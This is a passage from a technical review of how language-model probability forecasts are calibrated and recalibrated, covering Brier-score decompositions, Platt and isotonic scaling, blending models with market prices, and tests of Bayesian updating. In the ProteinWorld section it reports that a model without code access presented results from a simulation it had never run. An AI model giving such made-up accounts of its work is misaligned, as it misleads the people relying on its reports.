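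Searching for evidence lowered ECE for seven of the eight models but raised it from 0.125 to 0.139 for Qwen3.6-35B. On 54 questions that also had a price on the prediction market Polymarket, six of the models scored about as well as the market, and three of those scored slightly better. This strongly supports using the stated number, because a market price already combines what many traders know about the record and the latest news. However, the sample is small, and without search every model did worse than the market.

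Wang and colleagues also tested two models whose developers had trained them to give calibrated probabilities, JEV 1.13.0 and StartLux-Decision 27B. Neither could search, and their Brier scores of 0.260 and 0.245 were close to the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would score. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.202 without search, so training for calibration evidently doesn't make up for knowing little about the question.

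The models can also make the same mistakes as the public. They gave a 72 to 99% chance that Disney's live-action *Moana* would take more than $56.6 million on its opening weekend. This matched the industry consensus, which was well above that figure, but the film took $43.1 million.

In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) tested five older models on 1,499 questions about late 2025. They used the Murphy decomposition to split the Brier score, and they call the resolution term "refinement".

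| Model | Brier | Calibration term (lower is better) | Refinement term (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.134 | 0.013 | 0.085 |
| GPT-5 | 0.149 | 0.018 | 0.076 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.155 | 0.015 | 0.067 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.165 | 0.022 | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.179 | 0.026 | 0.054 |

Perfect calibration would have improved Gemini 3 Pro's score by only 0.013. Most of the difference between the best and worst models came from how well they distinguished events that happened from events that didn't. On a sample of 500 questions, Bosse and colleagues had a model research and forecast several related subquestions before the main question. This lowered Gemini 3 Pro's calibration term from 0.026 to 0.008, while refinement fell slightly, from 0.091 to 0.083. The overall Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. More research can therefore improve calibration even when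 there are no outcomes for fitting a correction.

Part of the remaining error arose because the forecasts were too high on average. The models' average forecasts were between 37 and 42%, but only 29.2% of the events happened. The calibration term is at least the square of this gap, which is 0.006 for a gap of 8 points and 0.016 for one of 13, so the models' shared overestimate accounted for much of the term. One cause may be questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months, which almost always resolved "no". About 30% of past yes-or-no questions on Metaculus have resolved "yes", a base rate that was available before the models made their forecasts and is close to the 29.2% observed here.

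## The case for taking the ranking from the model and the level from data

The five models' forecasts of events in late 2025 were too high on average. Lowering each model's forecasts by a constant in log-odds, chosen to match the earlier base rate on Metaculus, would have removed most of that error without changing the model's ranking of the events.

A language model's training text covers strokes, loans and elections far more broadly than any local data set, so the model can often identify which details make an event more likely. The text is much less likely to show how often the event happens at a particular hospital or bank. The model's estimate also depends on the wording of the prompt, the answer format and the model's training, none of which affects how likely the event is. Known outcomes are direct evidence about the level, and fitting one or two parameters to them is easy. Supporters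 of recalibration therefore argue that forecasters should use the model to rank cases and known outcomes to set the overall level of the probabilities.

### Evidence that the level is less reliable than the ranking

In the census-income test, having GPT-4o mini write its estimate as a number, rather than taking the estimate from its token probabilities, greatly improved its calibration but barely changed its AUROC. Plaut and colleagues found a related difference between calibration and AUROC in 14 chat models, all now long out of date. Most of the models put too much probability on their chosen answers, and the more accurate ones were not clearly better calibrated. The correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21, which could easily be chance. But the more accurate models were much better at giving their right answers higher probabilities than their wrong ones, with a correlation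 of 0.83 between accuracy and AUROC. Average AUROC was 0.52 for Falcon 7B, the least accurate model, and 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo, the most accurate.

The researchers then let the models decline to answer when their probability was below a threshold. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two, and declining scored zero. With a threshold chosen from just 20 questions with known answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 1.7 to 27.0 points per 100 questions. The probabilities were useful without correction because the threshold used only their order.

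Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, tested models on probabilities that follow directly from the prompt. If a bag holds 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, the chance of drawing red is just over 50%, but GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7%. On these and similar word problems, none of the 12 models did as well as a rule that always puts 70% on the more numerous option. Instruction tuning also made models concentrate their probability on one option much more than the base models did, even though the facts in the prompt were the same.

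In the same results, GPT-4o mini favoured whichever colour came first for some pairs of colours, regardless of the counts. If the order of the options varies from case to case, this bias raises some estimates and lowers others, which can distort the ranking in a way that no shared correction can undo. The user has to deal with the bias before applying any such correction, for instance by asking in both orders and averaging the estimates.

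### Four corrections on one example

Suppose a model assigns each of 400 hospital patients one of four estimated risks of readmission, with 100 patients at each. The mean estimate is 52.5%, but only 22.5% of the patients are readmitted. The table shows four corrections fitted to these outcomes.

| Model's estimate | Observed frequency | Intercept only | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
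| 20% | 5% | 4% | 38% | 7% | 5% |
| 40% | 20% | 9% | 46% | 13% | 17.5% |
| 60% | 15% | 19% | 54% | 21% | 17.5% |
| 90% | 50% | 58% | 69% | 49% | 50% |
| Brier score: 0.253 | | 0.151 | 0.237 | 0.149 | 0.147 |
| AUROC: 0.733 | | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.742 |

The original estimates have a worse Brier score than a constant forecast of 22.5%, which would score 0.174. The corrections were scored on the same patients used to fit them, which favours the more flexible ones.

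**Intercept correction** adds one number to every log-odds:

new log-odds = old log-odds + b.

Here b is −1.87, which divides every patient's odds by about 6.5. This keeps the patients in the same order, so AUROC can't change. Because b only has to match the mean estimate to the base rate, the hospital needs to know how many of these patients returned, but not which ones. The standard error of b is about 0.14 with 400 patients. With 40 patients it would be about 0.44, and the corrected odds could easily be off by half.

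**Temperature scaling** divides every log-odds by one positive number, T:

new log-odds = old log-odds / T.

Temperature scaling requires an outcome matched to each estimate. It also preserves AUROC, but it leaves an estimate of 50% unchanged and can't move any other estimate across 50%. In the example, T is 2.8 and the mean estimate barely moves, from 52.5% to 52%. The same limit appeared in *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Predicting Donor Kidney Discard* (2026), which tested ordinary statistical models. Temperature scaling left one model's calibration intercept almost unchanged at 0.49 and made another model's calibration worse.

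A temperature taken from other work can also make forecasts worse. Language models sometimes hedge. In one example from *AIA Forecaster* (2025), OpenAI's o3 lowered a forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unknowns. A standard remedy is to multiply all log-odds by √3, which turns 70% into 81%. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes a test of this remedy. The multiplier came from earlier work rather than from the forecasts' own outcomes, and the Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

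**Platt scaling** fits both a slope and an intercept:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b.

Here a is 0.71 and b is −1.61, so the correction lowers the estimates and makes them less extreme. Fitting it requires matched outcomes that include both events and non-events. If the estimates are already calibrated, the fit gives a = 1 and b = 0 and changes nothing, as *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) points out. That study divided its data into ten parts and corrected each part with a curve fitted to the other nine, so no estimate was corrected using its own outcome.

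AUROC stays the same as long as the slope a is positive and every case shares the same intercept. A slope of zero would give every case the base rate, and a negative slope would reverse the ranking. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses one slope but a separate intercept for each of nine question sources, with a penalty that keeps the source-specific adjustments small. These intercepts can change how cases from different sources rank against each other, as can the group-specific priors discussed earlier.

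Isotonic regression can fit any step function that never decreases. It goes through the cases from the lowest estimate to the highest and merges neighbouring groups whenever the observed frequency falls. In the example, 20% of the patients with a 40% estimate returned but only 15% of those with a 60% estimate, so both groups get 17.5%. This tie raises AUROC slightly on these patients because the two groups were in the wrong order. If that order was due to chance, the tie will lower AUROC on new patients.

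The flexibility of isotonic regression requires more data. In *Good Rankings, Wrong Probabilities* (2026), a study of models that predict cancer survival, isotonic regression failed in four of five data splits for each of three models, probably because each fit had only about 360 cases. Platt scaling improved the calibration of all three and left their rankings unchanged. On language-model forecasts, *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) reports slightly better Brier scores for isotonic regression than for Platt scaling in two comparisons (0.139 against 0.141, and 0.134 against 0.138). Platt scaling is usually the safer choice with a few hundred outcomes. With a few dozen, there may only be enough data to fit the intercept.

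### Platt scaling on language models' confidence

*Influences on LLM Calibration* (Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2025) applied Platt scaling to the probabilities that 12 models gave to their own answers. The table shows the results for Gemma2-27b, an open model from Google, on a set of factual questions with four kinds of prompt.

| Prompt | ECE before | ECE after | Brier before | Brier after | AUC before | AUC after |
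|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and written confidence | 0.445 | 0.282 | 0.417 | 0.293 | 0.704 | 0.690 |
| Answer only | 0.447 | 0.276 | 0.419 | 0.288 | 0.713 | 0.713 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.395 | 0.226 | 0.392 | 0.283 | 0.671 | 0.672 |
| Six examples first | 0.235 | 0.133 | 0.308 | 0.264 | 0.584 | 0.584 |

Platt scaling reduced ECE by more than a third with every prompt. AUC here means the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of answers kept as the confidence threshold changes, not AUROC. Like AUROC, this area depends only on the order of a given set of answers by confidence, so Platt scaling with a positive slope should leave it unchanged, as it does in the last three rows apart from a difference of 0.001.

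A negative slope doesn't explain the first row, where AUC falls by only 0.014, because it would have reversed the whole ranking and done far more damage. With the same prompt, AUC rose from 0.692 to 0.745 for another large model and fell from 0.703 to 0.653 for a third. The new values are close to the AUCs of the three models' written confidence, which were 0.685, 0.734 and 0.655. Only this prompt asks for a written confidence, so the researchers may have rescaled the written numbers in this column instead of the token probabilities. That is only a guess, and it doesn't explain every case. With the answer-only prompt, one small model's AUC on trivia questions rose from 0.750 to 0.810. Unless rounding or ties caused that change, no single increasing curve applied to the same scores could have produced it.

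The remaining ECE of 0.28 is also surprisingly large. Xia and colleagues fitted the curve by least squares to raw probabilities rather than log-odds, but an intercept fitted well to similar questions should still remove most of the average error. The high ECE therefore suggests a poor fit more than a limit of Platt scaling.

The results before correction support only part of the case for recalibration. ECE ranged from 0.235 to 0.447 depending on the prompt, so the level was unstable. But AUC also varied, from 0.584 to 0.713. Some of that variation may reflect changes in accuracy, which also affects AUC, but the table doesn't show that the ranking stays fixed when the level changes.

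Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, got much closer to full calibration. Their models rated texts for qualities such as politeness and gave their confidence that each rating was close to a human's. The researchers fitted each correction to 1,000 labelled texts per data set. These are the average results for the written confidence of DeepSeek-R1-7B, a small open model:

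| Correction | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.389 | 0.376 |
| Temperature | 0.283 | 0.250 |
| Platt | 0.026 | 0.157 |
| Isotonic | 0.031 | 0.161 |

They nevertheless warn of a "resolution collapse", in which Platt scaling and isotonic regression squeeze nearly all the estimates into a narrow range around the base rate. They prefer temperature scaling because it preserves the ranking. However, Platt scaling with a positive slope also preserves the ranking, and its Brier score here is far better. Temperature scaling's Brier score of 0.250 is what a constant estimate of 50% would get, so temperature scaling seems to have squeezed the estimates together too, but around the wrong value. If a model's confidence barely predicts whether it is right, its calibrated confidences have to be nearly equal, so the narrow range reflects a weak ranking that the wide spread of the original numbers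 had hidden.

### Resolved Market Forecasting

Recalibration can help less when most of a model's error comes from an inability to tell cases apart. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, measured both this error and miscalibration on Resolved Market Forecasting, a benchmark of 3,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. Each model saw only the question, with no search results or market price. The table covers questions that resolved on or after June 30, 2025, about half of the benchmark.

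| Model | Brier score | Constant base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.216 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 0.216 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 0.217 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.216 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.210 | 0.216 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 | 0.216 |

All four Claude models beat the constant forecast slightly. The comparison somewhat disadvantages them because the constant is the actual share of "yes" outcomes in the test, which nobody knew in advance. But some models' training data may include a few of the outcomes. Sonnet 4.6's training data run to January 2026, well past the start of the test period. Leaked outcomes probably don't explain the main result, since Opus 4.1 had the best score and its data end in March 2025.

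For Opus, the Murphy decomposition on these questions is 0.012 − 0.034 + 0.215 = 0.193. Perfect recalibration would remove the reliability term of 0.012 and lower the score to 0.181. The model's advantage over the constant forecast would grow by about half, from 0.022 to 0.034. That is a worthwhile gain for a correction with one or two fitted numbers, but most of the original uncertainty would remain.

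Recalibration could help Qwen2.5 7B more. Its forecasts were worse than the constant, and Platt scaling can always produce a constant forecast by setting the slope to zero. With enough outcomes, recalibration should therefore improve its Brier score by at least 0.018, even if its forecasts contain no useful information.

These Claude versions are old and couldn't search, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. In the July 2026 test described earlier, GPT-6 Astra could search, and its calibration error was small enough to be due to chance. For such a model, a correction fitted to a few hundred outcomes might add more error than it removes.

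### Combining a model with an outside forecast

A market or a panel of forecasters gives a separate starting probability for each event, instead of one base rate for all of them. The model can then adjust that probability. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, tested this on 4,974 resolved questions, with outside forecasts from prediction markets, forecasting crowds and statistical models. Four open language models, two from OpenAI and two from Meta, made their own forecasts without seeing the outside ones.

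If the outside forecast is g and the model's forecast is f, the simplest combination is

h = g + λ(f − g).

With a market at 70%, a model at 55% and λ = 0.2, the result is 67%. Let d = f − g be the disagreement and e = g − y the outside forecast's error, where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The expected Brier score of h is

E[(e + λd)²] = E[e²] + 2λE[de] + λ²E[d²].

The best λ is −E[de] / E[d²], and it lowers the score by E[de]² / E[d²]. For example, if E[d²] is 0.04 and E[de] is −0.008, the best λ is 0.2 and the score falls by 0.0016. The model can improve the score without being more accurate than the market if the market tends to be too high when the model is lower and too low when the model is higher.

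The full method, which Tiwari and colleagues call a competence gate, handles all four models at once. It works in four steps:

1. Fit one set of weights for the outside forecast and the four models to all earlier resolved questions. The weights add up to 1, but some can be negative.
2. Fit another set using only earlier questions from the same source, such as Polymarket.
3. Average the two sets, giving the source's own weights a share of n / (n + 50), where n is its number of resolved questions.
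4. Limit the result to between 0 and 1 and recalibrate it by isotonic regression on earlier forecasts.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Best single language model | 0.0946 |
| Best combination of language models only | 0.0873 |
| Outside forecast after Platt scaling | 0.0757 |
| Competence gate | 0.0732 |

The best language model's Brier score was 25% worse than the calibrated outside forecast's, but adding the models to that forecast improved its score by 3.35% (95% confidence interval 1.80 to 4.90%). The final isotonic regression could explain only a small part of this improvement, since the outside forecast still scored 0.0756 when calibrated with isotonic regression instead of Platt scaling.

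The gain varied between outside sources, and their accuracy alone did not explain the differences. It was about 0.005 for INFER, a forecasting crowd, but only 0.0004 for Polymarket, which is indistinguishable from zero. The models improved crowd forecasts from ForecastBench, another benchmark, by 0.003, even though those forecasts were slightly more accurate than Polymarket's. Across markets and crowds, the models' combined weight fell from 0.20 where the fewest people took part to 0.03 where the most did. Showing a model the outside forecast first roughly halved what it could add, presumably because its answer then repeated information from the forecast.

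A later test on 1,173 separate questions found a similar gain of 0.0023, but its confidence interval included zero. The evidence is therefore promising but inconclusive, and stronger models with search might warrant much larger weights. Unlike the recalibration described above, the gate can also reorder cases, so its success supports using outside information for the level but doesn't show that the model's own ranking should be kept.

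### Three objections

Recalibration needs known outcomes, and a user may have none. For this reason, *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* rejects Platt scaling as a substitute for training. However, an intercept correction needs only a count of events, which hospitals and lenders routinely have. The first election under a new voting system has no past events to count, so a forecaster would have to borrow outcomes from older elections. Choosing which ones involves the same judgement that the correction was supposed to avoid.

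A correction can also go out of date. If readmissions become rarer, the intercept fitted to last year's patients will be too high. The prior-shift formula can update it from the new base rate if each piece of evidence still has the same weight. A new prompt or model version can also make the correction outdated, even if the patients haven't changed. A curve fitted to Gemma2-27b's answer-only prompt would probably overcorrect its answers to a prompt with six examples, because the error before correction was only about half as large with that prompt.

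Tests of recalibration should therefore use cases later than those used to fit the correction. Tiwari and colleagues did this by fitting each correction only to outcomes already known at the time of the forecast. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* instead reports results from leaving out one forecast at a time. Other forecasts on the same question could stay in the fitting data, so the results may be too optimistic, as the paper acknowledges.

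The most serious objection is that recalibrating with a shared curve can't improve the ranking, because that takes information the curve doesn't contain. *CaliPPer* (2026), a method for models that predict molecular binding, varies the correction with distance from known cases, so it can reorder predictions. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* describes a calibrator trained on human forecasts as well as outcomes, which improved Claude Sonnet 4's Brier score from 0.146 to 0.125 and its AUC from 0.723 to 0.742. A user who has only a base rate can't get the AUC improvement and has to rely on the model to weigh the evidence well.

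## Whether models weigh evidence better than they set the starting level

A user who corrects only the base prior still relies on the model to judge which facts about a case matter and by how much. PRISM also relies on that judgement, because it assumes that a model compares two cases more reliably than it estimates either one. An outside base rate is enough if models start from the wrong level but weigh evidence about right. If they also weigh evidence badly, the base rate can correct the average while individual estimates stay wrong, which is a stronger reason to train the model or fit a correction to individual outcomes.

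### Why a new prior cannot fix doubled weights

Suppose 20% of a population has a disease and a test has three possible results. A negative result divides the odds of disease by 4, an unclear result leaves them unchanged, and a positive result multiplies them by 4. A model that doubles every evidence weight divides or multiplies the odds by 16 instead. The table shows the model's estimates with three base priors.

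| Test result | True probability | Prior 5.9% | Prior 20% | Prior 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 5.9% | 0.4% | 1.5% | 5.9% |
| Unclear | 20% | 5.9% | 20% | 50% |
| Positive | 50% | 50% | 80% | 94% |

Each prior produces the correct estimate in exactly one of the three cases. With the true base rate of 20% as the prior, the estimate after a positive result is still 30 points too high. Halving the weights would correct all three estimates, but fitting that correction requires outcomes matched to individual estimates, not just a count of events.

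Weights can also be wrong by different amounts. If a model gives too much weight to smoking and too little to age, it ranks some patients in the wrong order, and changing the prior or the slope can't correct the ranking.

### Coin flips

A coin with an unknown bias is a convenient test because Bayes' rule gives an exact answer. The prior can be written as a number of imaginary flips, α heads and β tails. After h real heads and t real tails, the estimated chance of heads is

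(α + h) / (α + β + h + t).

Someone who starts with 7 imaginary heads and 3 tails expects 70% heads. If the real coin then lands heads in 2 of 10 flips, the estimate falls to 45%, and after 20 heads in 100 flips it is 25%. Starting with one imaginary head and one tail would give 25% after 10 flips and 21% after 100. A poor prior therefore does less harm as evidence accumulates, provided the updates are right.

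In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) had small open models complete sentences such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and read off the token probabilities. Every model gave heads a higher probability than tails. The base models generally gave heads 60 to 80%, even when the prompt stated a different bias. Instruction-tuned models responded more to the stated bias, mainly when it was 0% or 100%.

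Showing the models flips worked better than describing the coin. Three flips were enough for a significant improvement, although even 100 didn't make the estimates fully correct. In another test, the coin's chance of heads changed from 75% to 25% after 50 flips. The models' estimates roughly followed a version of Bayes' rule that gives older flips less weight by multiplying the counts of heads and tails by a number γ, slightly below 1, before adding each new flip. If γ were 0.9, for example, all past flips together could never count as more than 10 flips. This discounting is sensible if the coin's chance of heads changes, but it loses useful evidence if the chance stays the same.

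Gupta and colleagues conclude that most of the error came from poor priors rather than faulty updates, which would justify correcting the prior alone. The base models also largely ignored a bias stated in the prompt, which suggests making the correction outside the model. But the models were small and the task was very simple. Within one family, ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the larger models were no better at using the coin flips.

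A later test found less agreement with Bayes' rule. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) showed seven instruction-tuned models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, a series of coin flips one at a time. The smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger ones often moved close to 0% or 100% when the exact answer was far from both. The researchers call the agreement in the earlier study "highly circumstantial".

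The coin-flip prompt asked the model to predict the next flip, so some of the overshoot may come from the model picking the likelier answer. That explains the results less well on a second task, in which the models rated patients' symptoms on a four-level scale of urgency. They often moved cases from "urgent", the second-highest level, up to "emergency", with error rates of 54 to 95%. If the overshoot on coins is real, a new prior would not fix it, and the small and large models would need opposite changes to their evidence weights.

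### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested a wider range of evidence by comparing a model's updates with its own likelihoods. In one example, they give the model a text ending in "My favourite author is" and read off the probabilities of William Shakespeare and Jane Austen. They then insert the sentence "I prefer reading social observers" and read the probabilities again. The observed update is the change in the log-odds between Shakespeare and Austen. For the expected update, they state the favourite author first and measure how likely the model finds the words about social observers.

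With c₁ and c₂ for the two authors and x for the evidence, the definitions are:

expected update = log [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)]

observed update = log [P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)]

BCC = correlation between expected and observed updates.

A model that followed Bayes' rule exactly would have a Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) of 1, because the rule makes the two updates equal. Over 6,460 comparisons, scores ranged from 0.48 for a GPT-2 model with 0.14 billion parameters to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with 15 billion. BCC rose steadily with model size, and its correlation with the logarithm of the number of parameters was 0.906.

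However, a correlation doesn't depend on the size of the updates, so a model that made every update half as large as it should would still have a BCC of 1. Imran and colleagues also report the slope of observed against expected updates, which should be 1 but was 0.30 to 0.48 in the ten models they list. At 0.48, evidence that should multiply the odds by 10 multiplies them by about 3. Random error in the measured likelihoods would also flatten the slope, so the true shortfall may be smaller.

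The rise in BCC is good evidence that larger models update more consistently in the right direction, but it doesn't support correcting only the prior. The updates are so small that high estimates would still be too low and low estimates too high. Models don't always react too little to evidence, since they overreacted on EDB-Bio. BCC also can't detect wrong likelihoods, and the study covers only base models of up to about 15 billion parameters.

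### Poker hands and base-rate neglect

Poker is a harder test because the evidence includes an opponent's bets, which may be bluffs. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain collected 1,084 estimates from Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B about its opponent's hand in two-player games. They compared these with two exact calculations, one using only the cards and the other also using the opponent's actions.

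Most starting hands in poker are weak. The exact calculation gave "trash" hands a probability of 66%, but the model gave them 17%. This is severe base-rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to how common something is. Correcting 17% to 66% multiplies the odds by more than nine, and a user could easily do it with a table of hands.

The model's updates were three to six times too large, and their correlation with the correct updates was only about 0.06. Shrinking them would reduce the errors, but they would still hardly help the model tell whether an opponent's hand was strong or weak. Of these results, this is the strongest evidence against correcting the prior alone, although it comes from a single older model in a single game. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) also found that models' updates drifted away from Bayes' rule as a game went on.

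### Reasoning, tools and training

Llama-3.1-70B is not a reasoning model, and reasoning can make a large difference. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) introduces ProteinWorld, a benchmark about invented proteins and experiments. The prompt states the prior and all the distributions needed to calculate the exact answer.

In one example, four proteins start at 25% each. One measurement then practically rules out two of them and makes the third 29 times as likely as the fourth, so the correct probabilities are 96.7% and 3.3%. Without reasoning, Google's Gemma-4-31B gave 64.3% and 35.7%. It ranked the right protein first but made it only 1.8 times as likely as the other, which is about a sixth of the correct evidence weight in log-odds. Because the prompt supplied the correct prior, the whole error came from weighing the evidence, and no correction to the base rate could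 have helped.

With reasoning switched on, the same model gave exactly 96.7% and 3.3%. Reasoning models in general stayed close to the correct answer on these problems, regardless of the number of experiments.

A harder version has no exact formula and requires a simulation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the need for one, but when it had no way to run code, it reported results from a simulation it had not run. In one case, it gave a protein a probability of 84.7% when the correct value was 26.1%. When it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and gave 26.6%.

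These results show that a model can calculate an update when it has the likelihoods. For a stroke patient, it would usually have to estimate for itself how much more common hypertension is among people who later have strokes. The study's version of Twenty Questions is closer to that situation, because the model uses its own likelihoods for each answer to guess an animal. Reasoning helped there too, and Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent with Bayes' rule for up to ten questions. But a model that updates consistently can still reach wrong conclusions if its likelihoods are inaccurate.

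Another result supports PRISM's choice to put both descriptions of a person into one prompt. When Filbry and colleagues asked about related events in separate chats, the answers broke basic rules of probability, such as giving two wordings of the same event the same probability, in more than half the scenarios for almost every model and rule. When they asked within a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in three of the 30 scenarios and Gemma in one. Using one prompt should therefore make PRISM's comparison more consistent, though the difference could still be too large or too small.

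Training can also improve how models weigh evidence. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, studied models that, in each of five rounds, recommended one of three flights to a user and then saw which one the user preferred. One version of Gemma-2 9B was trained on users' true choices, and another on the recommendations of a program that applied Bayes' rule to the choices made so far. On new users, the first version agreed with the program 69% of the time and the second 84%, while the original model was close to the 33% expected by chance.

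The true choice may depend on preferences that the user hasn't revealed yet, so training on it can be a poor way to teach a model what the evidence supports. The measure favours the model trained on the program's answers, and few real tasks come with a program that can compute the right update. Still, the result suggests that training may improve a model that weighs evidence badly.

### The Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster

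Kevin Murphy used the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster (BLF), described in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, to compare a language model's own updates with an explicit sum of evidence weights in forecasts of real events. BLF uses a language model to answer yes-or-no questions, searching the web and other sources for up to ten steps. At each step, the model updates a short record of its probability, its confidence, the evidence for and against, and the questions still open. Despite the system's name, the model does not use a formula to get from one probability to the next.

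One question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the model started at 50%, dropped to 5% because such renamings usually fail, and rose to 65% when it found the US president's executive order on the name. Several more searches were inconclusive. When it submitted its forecast, the model reasoned that the site used static maps, which could take years to update, and lowered its estimate to 28%. The answer was no. The last change came from reconsidering evidence the model already had, so a running sum updated only by new search results could not have produced it.

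For the explicit version, Murphy replayed the same search results and updated the probability by this formula:

posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + α × (sum of log-likelihood ratios).

To get each ratio, Google's Gemini-3-Flash rated from 0 to 10 how typical the new evidence would be if the answer were yes. In a separate call, it did the same assuming the answer were no. The log-likelihood ratio is

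log [(rating if yes + 0.5) / (rating if no + 0.5)],

where the 0.5 keeps a rating of zero from producing an infinite weight. Ratings of 8 and 3, for example, give log (8.5 / 3.5) = 0.89. Asking the model for the log-ratio directly worked worse, because the answers were inflated and often had the wrong sign.

The factor α scales down the evidence but not the prior. It is below 1 because search results overlap. If three articles repeat one report worth 0.89, the plain sum counts that report three times, and an α of one third would correct the error.

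The best α ranged from 0 to 0.35 across versions. It was 0 when Gemini-3-Flash rated the full text of each search result alongside the full text of all earlier ones, so those forecasts were most accurate when they ignored the evidence. The most accurate version showed the model short summaries along with BLF's record of the evidence so far. Its best α was 0.35, so even the strongest possible ratings, 10 and 0, multiplied the odds by only 2.9.

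The table compares it with the prior alone and with BLF's own updates. The prior was the market price where one existed and 50% otherwise. The Brier Index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher scores are better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50.

| Forecast | Brier Index | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior alone | 63.08 | 0.136 | 0.117 |
| Best explicit update | 65.73 | 0.117 | 0.103 |
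| BLF's own update | 70.38 | 0.088 | 0.083 |

The explicit update improved the Brier score only about 40% as much as BLF's own update did. Combining a good prior with separately rated evidence therefore worked less well than letting the model judge everything together. This doesn't show that BLF weighed each search result correctly, as the Ibis0 classifier's oversized steps on EDB-Bio illustrate.

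The comparison covers only 80 questions with 154 outcomes, too few to separate the better explicit versions from one another. Murphy also chose α on the same questions used for the scores. This favours the explicit method, so the advantage of BLF's own update may be larger than it looks. However, the ratings came from a weaker model than the Gemini-3.1-Pro used in most of the paper's agent runs, and the prompt allowed only a single integer as the answer. A stronger model allowed to write out its reasoning might produce better ratios.

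Platt scaling produced no clear overall improvement in BLF's own forecasts with Gemini-3.1-Pro. Any error in level or slope that those forecasts shared was probably small, so a new shared prior would have corrected little.

### Crowd prices and historical base rates in BLF

Murphy tested two kinds of outside prior by adding them to BLF's prompt. For questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, the prior was the current price or crowd forecast, and adding it improved BLF's forecasts substantially. On 200 such questions, BLF with this prior had a Brier Index of 83.8, compared with 81.5 for the crowd forecast alone, a difference that could be due to chance. A market price also reflects what traders know about the individual event, so the improvement from adding it doesn't show that BLF had merely started from the wrong level.

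The other prior was a historical base rate for each type of question, such as 0% for a new vaccine appearing within a few months, 99% for a swimming world record surviving, and 58% for a share price rising. Using these rates as forecasts, without any language model, gave a Brier Index of 58.3 on 200 questions, compared with 50 for always saying 50%. Adding them to BLF's prompt made almost no difference. BLF scored 62.7 on these questions, which Murphy attributes to it finding better data by searching.

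A historical base rate was mostly redundant for this agent. It may be more useful at a hospital, where the local readmission rate is in internal records that a web search can't reach.

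## Where the base prior should come from: records, experts or the model

A base prior for stroke could come from hospital records, a panel of doctors or a language model, and the three numbers might easily differ tenfold. In PRISM's main tests, Nan and colleagues took the base logit from a language model, although they note that historical statistics or human experts could be more reliable. Before comparing these sources, a user has to know which probability the method needs, because an accurate figure for the wrong kind of person can make every estimate worse.

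### Which probability the method needs

The base prior should be the average risk in the population for PRISM's general version and the risk of the reference instance for its tabular version. Someone who matches the reference instance on every factor gets the base prior as their estimate.

For stroke, the probability is 0.1% for the reference instance, a 40-year-old man with no major risk factors, and 4.87% for the whole data set. Using 4.87% as the base prior would give this man the average risk and make everyone's odds about 51 times as high as using 0.1%. When an event is rare, a high-risk minority often accounts for much of the average, so a typical person's risk is well below it. A national prevalence is therefore the wrong input for the tabular version, even if it is accurate.

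The base logit is easier to choose indirectly, by looking at the average estimate it produces, than by counting strokes among men like the reference instance. Counting would give the right number in principle, but at a risk of 0.1%, only one in 1,000 such men would have a stroke, and the whole data set has just 5,110 people.

### Fitting the base logit to a known prevalence

Even in the general version, the correct prevalence can produce the wrong average. Suppose 5% of the population has the disease, and the contributions add up to +2 for half the population and −2 for the other half.

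| Base prior | Estimate with +2 | Estimate with −2 | Mean estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 0.7% | 14% |
| 1.45% | 9.8% | 0.2% | 5% |

With a base prior of 5%, the mean estimate is almost three times the true prevalence because the contributions cancel out in log-odds but not in probability. Adding 2 to the log-odds raises 5% by 23 percentage points, while subtracting 2 lowers it by only about 4. A mean of 5% requires a base prior of about 1.45%.

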